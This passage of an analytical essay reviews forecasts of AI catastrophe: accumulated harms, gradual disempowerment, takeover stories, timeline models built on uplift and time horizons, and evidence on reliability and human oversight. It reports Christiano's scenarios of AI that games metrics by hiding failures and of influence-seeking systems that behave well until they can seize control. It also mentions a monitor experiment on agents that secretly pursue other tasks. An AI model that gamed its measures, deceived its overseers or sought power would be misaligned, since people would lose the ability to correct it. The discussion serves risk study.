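The accidents Perrow describes can happen without a clever machine or a careless operator. A network of AI agents that act on one another's output within seconds could easily have both of the properties he identifies, complex interactions and tight coupling. His theory explains why a plant or a market might fail, but a forecast of worldwide catastrophe also has to explain why the failure would spread so far and why nobody would recover from it.

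### When repair falls behind

The last assumption is that harm outpaces repair. Suppose that each year's uncaught errors join a backlog of uncorrected cases. Caseworkers clear half of the backlog every year, but they have the staff for at most 12,000 cases. With 10,000 new errors a year, the backlog eventually stops growing. Each year, the caseworkers then face 10,000 old cases and 10,000 new ones, clear 10,000 of them and carry the other 10,000 forward.

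If a modest decline in checking leads to 15,000 new errors a year, they can still clear only 12,000. The backlog, which would otherwise be stable, then grows by 3,000 a year for as long as nothing else changes.

The ceiling of 12,000 is invented, and the result depends entirely on it. If the agency hired more staff as complaints came in, the backlog would level off again at a higher level. Even a backlog that grows forever becomes a catastrophe only if unrepaired harm damages the ability to repair, so that the ceiling falls as the backlog grows.

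### From many small harms to a collapse

Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms from AI might accumulate until a whole society is too weak to recover from some triggering event. She contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with a decisive one, about a superintelligence.

She separates the two by how the damage starts and spreads. A single superintelligence would reach almost every part of society at once, and nothing would hold it back. Many ordinary AI systems would each disturb a few areas, such as markets or elections, and these disturbances would amplify one another where the areas meet. Each disturbance would leave society a little less able to correct itself.

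Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design more dangerous germs. People censor themselves because they assume that somebody is always watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

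Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Minor faults in AI systems become serious because conditions no longer resemble those the systems were built for, and the failures reach hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

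The scenario is useful because it shows where harms could compound. Distrust, for example, matters far more in a blackout than on an ordinary day. But it is only partly a neglect forecast, because a deliberate attack sets off the collapse. It also assumes AI that maintains and improves itself and does most creative work, which is why the promised new jobs never appear. Without the attackers and that degree of automation, society would still be fragile and have many faulty systems, but it would be much less likely to collapse irreversibly.

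Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because supply chains and economies recovered.

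### Losing control by degrees

Other writers have tried to explain why recovery might stop working. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered two alternatives to the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first, "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, police can train a system to reduce reported crime more easily than one to reduce actual crime. In this story, both fall at first, but later the system also lowers reported crime by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

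Christiano expects people to notice and correct the measure, and he expects this to work for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, correcting them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then use machine learning to make the corrections, and it too is optimized for a measurable target. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Most people are getting richer, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is.

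In the second story, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well for as long as doing so gains them more influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes several automated systems fail at once, at a time when people depend on them too heavily to recover. Christiano warned that if society deals with every small failure promptly, it may never have the medium-sized disaster that would have persuaded it to act. He also contrasted this outcome with Perrow's kind of accident, after which the survivors can at least clear up, whereas here they would share the world with capable systems that they could not get rid of.

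A comment under the essay complains that its gentle wording misleads readers. The commenter argues that for humans to lose permanently, AI systems would have to control military force that humanity could not overcome, even if the story never mentions a robot army. This is a fair point about how much ability the stories require. Christiano's first story begins with blindness and neglect in a world much like the present, but it ends with machines that reason better than everyone who might correct them. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be against it. He put "people" in quotation marks because most of them would be AI systems by then.

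*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar outcome without AI systems that seek power. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people for labour and thought, so they cannot run for long if they ruin the people they need. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did the work, companies would no longer need to pay most people, who would then have less to spend.

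States would likewise come to need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to them less. Even dictators are limited by the fact that soldiers can refuse to fire, and an automated police force or army would remove that limit. In the mild version of this forecast, people stay rich but lose their say in what happens, and in the extreme version they can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy produces more than ever. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. If that is right, workers would have little reason to protest while protest would still work.

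*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this story as a flowchart in which AI spreads, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to meet basic needs. The last step is the weak point, because a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, so that people who lost their jobs could still afford food.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution solves the economic problem by making everybody dependent on the state, just as the state stops depending on them. This argument applies only once AI competes with people in almost every role, including those of officials and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore belongs between the two kinds of forecast. It does not assume a sudden jump in ability or machines far beyond the best humans, but it does assume far more than today's systems doing today's jobs badly.

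### Whether there is time for repair

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have decades to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but stayed under human control. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, such as the language model, building products with it, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company that buys an AI system still has to reorganise its work around it, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor present this forecast as their view of the median outcome and give no probabilities.

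In the uncaught-error formula, slow diffusion keeps the number of uses low while the error rate falls, and gives reviewers time to learn where a system fails. Early failures also happen on a small scale. *AI as Normal Technology* treats resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main defence against catastrophe. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design.

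The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, starting with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety worries will slow the adoption of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, has its own reasons to expect rapid adoption, but a forecast of harm through neglect has to assume it too, because the harm begins with organisations rushing to use AI whatever the risk. People who fear superintelligence and people who fear careless automation can therefore both disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

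Slow diffusion does not protect against every harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but thought that new dangers in hacking and biology might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. A criminal can misuse AI without first reorganising a company, so for misuse Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument about whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and about how well society prepares.

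They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Restricting access to powerful models does all of this to some degree. They also think it is brittle, because it depends on a single barrier and rivals can match the leading models within months. Resilience relies on many separate defences. In software security, their main example, anyone has for years been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. For biological attacks they recommend closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

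Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that during the earlier transition, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, since many of these have weak defences now. Thompson credits them with observing that a new technology normally goes through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Someone who forecasts harm through neglect could accept all of this and differ only in expecting the chaos to be worse this time.

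The essay's explanation of why governments have neglected resilience is itself close to a forecast of harm through neglect. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the United States has spent decades adding points where someone can block a decision. Restricting a few companies is easier and more satisfying. As of May 2026, the two authors had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate supported, such as transparency rules and audits.

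Slow diffusion gives society time for repairs, but the people who would have to make them are the ones a neglect forecast expects to fail. This is a serious weakness in the optimistic case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan sums up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". The May 2026 essay gives good reasons to doubt that we're on track.

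### Thresholds and the missing repairs

In the backlog example, the result depended on an invented limit of 12,000 repairs a year. The accumulative hypothesis depends on similar limits, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh says that small disruptions become catastrophic once they pass critical thresholds, but leaves the values of those thresholds to other work. In a note, she acknowledges that researchers still have to model the feedback between harms and check the models against historical data. Kulveit and colleagues include the tipping points beyond which people lose their influence in their list of questions that need research.

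Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to a dangerous total. The comparison makes her hypothesis look stronger than it is, because carbon dioxide from every source mixes into one atmosphere, and scientists can measure the amount. Hacked refrigerators, biased loan decisions and disillusioned voters have no common unit. These harms may well make one another worse, but someone has to show it for each pair.

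In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. count only feedback that increases the danger. They leave out feedback that reduces it, such as strikes, new laws and changes in public opinion, and so describe a society that slides into disaster almost without resisting. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811–1812 and the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

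The charge is mostly right but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh includes local recoveries in her diagram of the accumulative pathway, and in her note on modelling she asks when corrective feedback would stop containing the damage. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to the objection that states, markets and cultures would keep one another in check, and reply that influence between these institutions can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes.

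People can also resist AI without fixing its faults. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He thinks AI could provoke conflict between people who depend on the industry and people it has pushed aside, and that some of the most serious disruption may come from society's reaction to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. Such conflict would make a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it would not make the future safe, because a society in violent conflict is little better at fixing faulty software.

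In the backlog example, suppose that a blackout halves the number of cases the caseworkers can handle, from 12,000 to 6,000 a year. With 10,000 new errors, the backlog grows by 4,000 in the first year. If the staff then return to full strength, it shrinks back towards its old level. The damage becomes permanent only if the larger backlog itself keeps the staff from returning, and the defenders have to prove a link of this kind. Kasirzadeh asserts one in her scenario, where distrust prevents people from restoring order, but she doesn't estimate how strong it is. She may be right to conclude that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't establish how probable either is.

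Kulveit and colleagues offer the best answer, because they explain why societies would become less able to repair the harm. Past societies recovered from terrible governments and ideologies partly because those governments and ideologies still needed people, and collapsed when they failed to support them. If AI removes that need, past recoveries are a poor guide. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene now, although they know of no concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Their explanation works only when AI can replace people nearly everywhere. While AI stays near its present ability, governments still need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A forecaster who expects neglect of AI at that level to end in catastrophe therefore needs another reason why the repairs would stop.

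## Models that extrapolate trends in AI ability and reliability

Forecasters need more than an argument about an intelligence explosion or neglected faults to predict a date. They have to pick something measurable, work out how fast it is changing and decide what value would mark the predicted event. The AI Futures Project does this in the AI Futures Model, which replaced the calculations behind *AI 2027*.

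### How the AI Futures Model reaches its dates

The model follows AI through a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at research that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence. No company will ever face exactly the choices that define the first two milestones, so outsiders may struggle to tell when somebody has built an Automated Coder.

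Between milestones, the model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better software. If a new method achieves the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, then the same computing power counts as ten times as much effective compute. Each tenfold rise adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI). In August 2026 the model put the leading AI at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year. The difficulty is deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate it in three ways.

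The original method extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can complete coding tasks of the length an Automated Coder would have to manage. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Their favourite method extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. This method has a clearer endpoint, because an AI that makes engineers 20 or 30 times faster is probably close to replacing them.

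The remaining method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which at the current pace means tenfold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and assume that revenue will multiply by five to seven each year. If an Automated Coder would bring in ten times today's revenue, reaching that level would take 12 months at tenfold annual growth and about 17 months at fivefold growth. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's update distrusted this method most. One pointed out that trial projects and vendor financing can keep revenue growing even when ability doesn't improve. Another said that competition can hold revenue down while ability rises.

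All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the same model of effective compute and the same three people chose the settings for each. The AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift calculation before choosing his uplift settings.

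Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output by hand. In August 2026 they gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are only about two years apart, but the last column spans four decades. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. An earlier version put a similar milestone at December 2028, while his own estimate was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because it felt too confident. Adjusting by hand can also make forecasts inconsistent. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, November 2028,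 came a month before his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, although an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything should already beat them at AI research.

The dates have also moved a lot in a short time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it predicted less speedup before that point. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was then late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027.

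The August dates all apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This was unclear before, because the forecasters' supplementary notes implied that they allowed for political delays, while some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. The condition matters more now because in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the companies do slow down, nobody will be able to check the August dates.

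### The uplift calculation

The simplest version of the favourite method needs only three numbers and a formula. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all, so uplift minus 1 measures the help. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

months to target = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast with AI, and the doubling time applies to the added speed, which is the uplift minus 1. The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the uplift reaches the target in May 2028. If engineers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the added speed has to grow from 0.2 to 19, a factor of 95. This takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months,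 and moves the date to May 2029.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 |

The target has little effect on the date, since raising it from 20 to 32, the value the full model gives, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the whole answer, so a doubling time twice as long doubles the wait. Present uplift enters the formula as a logarithm, so halving it adds only one doubling time. Even so, estimates of present uplift differ so widely that they can move the date by more than two years.

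In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, one reader objected to the method itself because uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, whereas an Automated Coder works without people. If a programmer is 50 times faster with AI but the AI alone produces nothing usable, the company still needs the programmer. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much of the work it could do alone. That is plausible while AI is taking over ordinary tasks one by one, but less convincing for the last few tasks, such as deciding what the program should do, which determine whether the company can dismiss any programmers.

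### What people know about uplift

The lowest figure in the table comes from a METR study published in February 2026, which found that AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this range was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

Surveys of company staff give much higher numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. Their median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true number was a little lower and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Taken at face value, the lowest METR figure implies that the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030, and the survey figure implies autumn 2027.

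The doubling time also comes mainly from surveys. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The help, measured as uplift minus one, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings of two months each. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months, partly out of respect for researchers who think the growth is slower.

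They argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't distort the doubling time if staff inflate the help by the same factor each time. This is correct, but the two surveys used different methods. The earlier figure is a median from employees chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. If true uplift rose from 1.25 to only 2, the help grew fourfold, from 0.25 to 1, and the doubling time before any correction was 3.5 months instead of two.

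In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, looked at what the eightfold rise implies for researchers. If they used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still requires just as much of that work, then even instant coding could at most double their output of code. Since output rose eightfold, either the other work also got faster or people are now writing code that they would once have considered not worth the effort, in which case much of the extra code has little value.

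METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey it designed in May, with one question about how much faster people worked and three about how much more valuable their output was. Getting a better answer requires a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

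### A report from inside Anthropic

In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress had sped up, because Mythos was only one data point and an unusually large increase in computing power might explain it. Much better evidence came six months later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use.

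METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

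Unreleased models were important to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models make that reading untenable.

A speedup of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone produced a speedup of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure, which its forecasting model had treated as unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026. All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

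This is a large change to make after three months, and much of it rests on one set of estimates. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. At 1.4, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

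Lifland and colleagues partly reached the new dates by running the old model and keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. In those simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. Matching November's speedup does not make the simulations right about 2027, particularly as the forecasters have not settled why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which leave out most of the old model, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

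The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people are correcting for not having believed what the companies had been telling them for months.

METR also collected staff estimates. According to The Indian Express, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Using 12 in the uplift formula gives an Automated Coder in four months. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

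A twelvefold gain in productivity would also be expected to produce more than a 1.7-fold gain in progress, unless something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, is limiting research. In the earlier formula for that bottleneck, these figures imply an α of only about 0.2, which would make an intelligence explosion much harder to start. If the true productivity gain were threefold, α would be about 0.5. People who believe the staff surveys should therefore expect an Automated Coder sooner, but expect it to speed up AI progress less.

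Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details would risk giving others "a road map" to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but withholding the details makes the forecast's most influential measurement one of the hardest to verify. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

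### Whether the time-horizon trend bends upward

METR calculates its time horizons by giving AI a large set of tasks and rating each task by how long it took people. It originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. After METR revised its tasks early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace for recent models at a factor of ten a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

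The dispute is about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. One reason to think they will is that going from a one-year project to a two-year project requires few new skills, while going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires many. The table shows how much a change in the doubling time matters, starting from four months.

| Each doubling takes | 7 doublings (128 times longer tasks) | 14 doublings (about 16,000 times) |
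|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 31 months |
| The same time | 28 months | 56 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 112 months |

The bend changes the forecast by about a year if the target is nearby, but a distant target could be under three years away or more than nine, depending on the bend. The two uncertainties multiply because nobody knows which target corresponds to an Automated Coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that this one setting could move the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the question, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range more. The AI Futures Project later made uplift its main method for much the same reason. Uplift is badly measured, unlike time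 horizons, but it has a clearer target.

Part of any change in the trend's slope may come from how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An AI can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of working time. This pattern could have made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it cannot explain rapid growth among current models, whose tasks are much longer than half an hour.

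In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times behind METR's measurements. METR had averaged the times of the people who finished a task and treated the result as exact. Allowing for uncertainty and for people who failed changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is four months, an error that large shifts a forecast date by about five months, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the bend. A remaining, untested problem is that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time as well.

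Ramez Naam makes a more damaging criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI, where tasks are messier and were not chosen for being easy to grade. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest, and the gap was widening. The data cover only four months, and Naam has little from Anthropic, where METR found its acceleration. But his evidence concerns real research work, which AI must be able to do for the superintelligence forecast to hold.

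### High scores and dependable work

Naam's comparison matters to neglect forecasts too, because they assume that organisations hand work to AI before it is dependable. A time horizon at 50% success says little about this, since few hospitals would accept a system that fails half the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

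0.5^(t/10).

For an 80% chance of success, the task can last only about 3.2 hours, compared with about nine minutes for 99% and less than one minute for 99.9%. If every horizon doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach today's 50% horizon. During that time, someone following the 50% horizon could believe that AI can do ten-hour jobs and give it ten-hour jobs that need 99% reliability.

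Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so their actual success rates may be higher than the curve implies. But an average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. An AI that always completes the same 80% of tasks is easy to manage, because its users can learn to do the other 20% themselves. If it fails a different 20% every time, they have to check everything. Rabanser, Narayanan and Kapoor set out to measure this capability-reliability gap in *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*.

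The two Princeton researchers also doubt that benchmarks measure the right work. In passages quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they observe that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, and leaves out skills lawyers need that are harder to test. More generally, they argue that the easier a task is to mark automatically, the less it tends to resemble professional work. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

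Training may widen the difference. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody knows for months whether the choice was good. Some tasks in METR's November tests called for this kind of judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results.

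In April 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors introduced open-world evaluations, which give AI long, messy tasks instead of exam questions. An August study then concluded that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Its subtitle calls the evidence early, and it covers two case studies, too few to estimate a success rate. Its conclusion still bears directly on the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If judgement is the hard part of research, the METR index, which favours tasks with checkable answers, could rise for some time before AI is ready to take over research.

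The argument that AI does well only on artificial tests has nevertheless become much weaker. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that somebody paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for each of two other leading models.

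Although the success rate rose sixteenfold, the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, so if clients sent agents two thirds more projects than before, the total number of failures would be about the same. Clients have good reason to send many more than that. Very few people were tempted to rely on an agent that failed 39 times out of 40, but one that succeeds two times in five is worth using, even though it needs constant checking. For a neglect forecast, the improvement may therefore have increased the danger for the time being. Whether it has depends on how many of the failures clients notice, which the index does not measure.

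### Modelling oversight and repair

The AI Futures Model has settings for research taste (skill at choosing promising experiments), the difficulty of the last coding tasks and the time it takes to train a new model, but none for the share of AI mistakes that people catch or the number of faults an institution can repair in a year. The AI Futures Project can use it to estimate how much a cut in computing power would delay the milestones, though. One reader of the August update on the project's site wished that another group would publish matching forecasts of government policy. Another reader had loosely tracked the chances of a pause, without a detailed model, and had used some of that analysis in labour automation forecasts for the prediction site Metaculus.

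Some parts of a model of oversight already exist. Kulveit and colleagues have a simplified model of wages that concerns the loss of bargaining power. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI reviewed another's actions and flagged whether it was secretly pursuing a different task. The monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent's. With enough such results, a forecaster could estimate how the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch will change as agents improve. Second Thoughts also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a growing percentage of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Labour statistics could test that prediction and show whether the supply of human checkers is keeping up with the use of AI.

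A first version could be as simple as the uplift calculation, because the formula for uncaught errors has only three inputs. Company records could supply the amount of use, and tests like the Remote Labor Index could supply the error rate. Researchers would have to measure the share of errors that people miss by watching them check an AI's work.

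## Experiments on human oversight and on AI behaviour

### Doctors who get wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that measured how many AI errors radiologists miss. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

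| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
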